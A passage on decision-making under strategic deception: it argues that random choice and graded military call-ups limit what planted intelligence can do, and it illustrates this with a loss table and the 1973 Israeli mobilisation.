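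This is a good argument against general suspicion, but a commander who trusts no one can still place his reserve by drawing lots. Planted distrust can raise his average loss to at most 4, whereas a planted report that he fully trusts can raise it to 8.

The objection is stronger where the guaranteed result is very expensive. Israel in 1973 could have protected itself against every surprise only by keeping its reservists permanently in uniform. A graded response is cheaper. Suppose a cabinet faces these losses, in invented units that include the cost of the call-up:

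| Response | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No call-up | 0 | 40 |
| Partial call-up | 1 | 26 |
| Full call-up | 8 | 13 |

The partial call-up is the best choice whenever the chance of an attack is between about 7 and 35 per cent. The cabinet can therefore act before it has decided whether the neighbour is only holding an exercise, and an initiator who lowers the cabinet's estimate from 30 per cent to 10 does not change its decision. But an initiator who knows these thresholds will try to get the estimate down to 5 per cent. Each call-up that is not followed by an attack also makes the next warning easier to dismiss, as happened in Israel in 1973.
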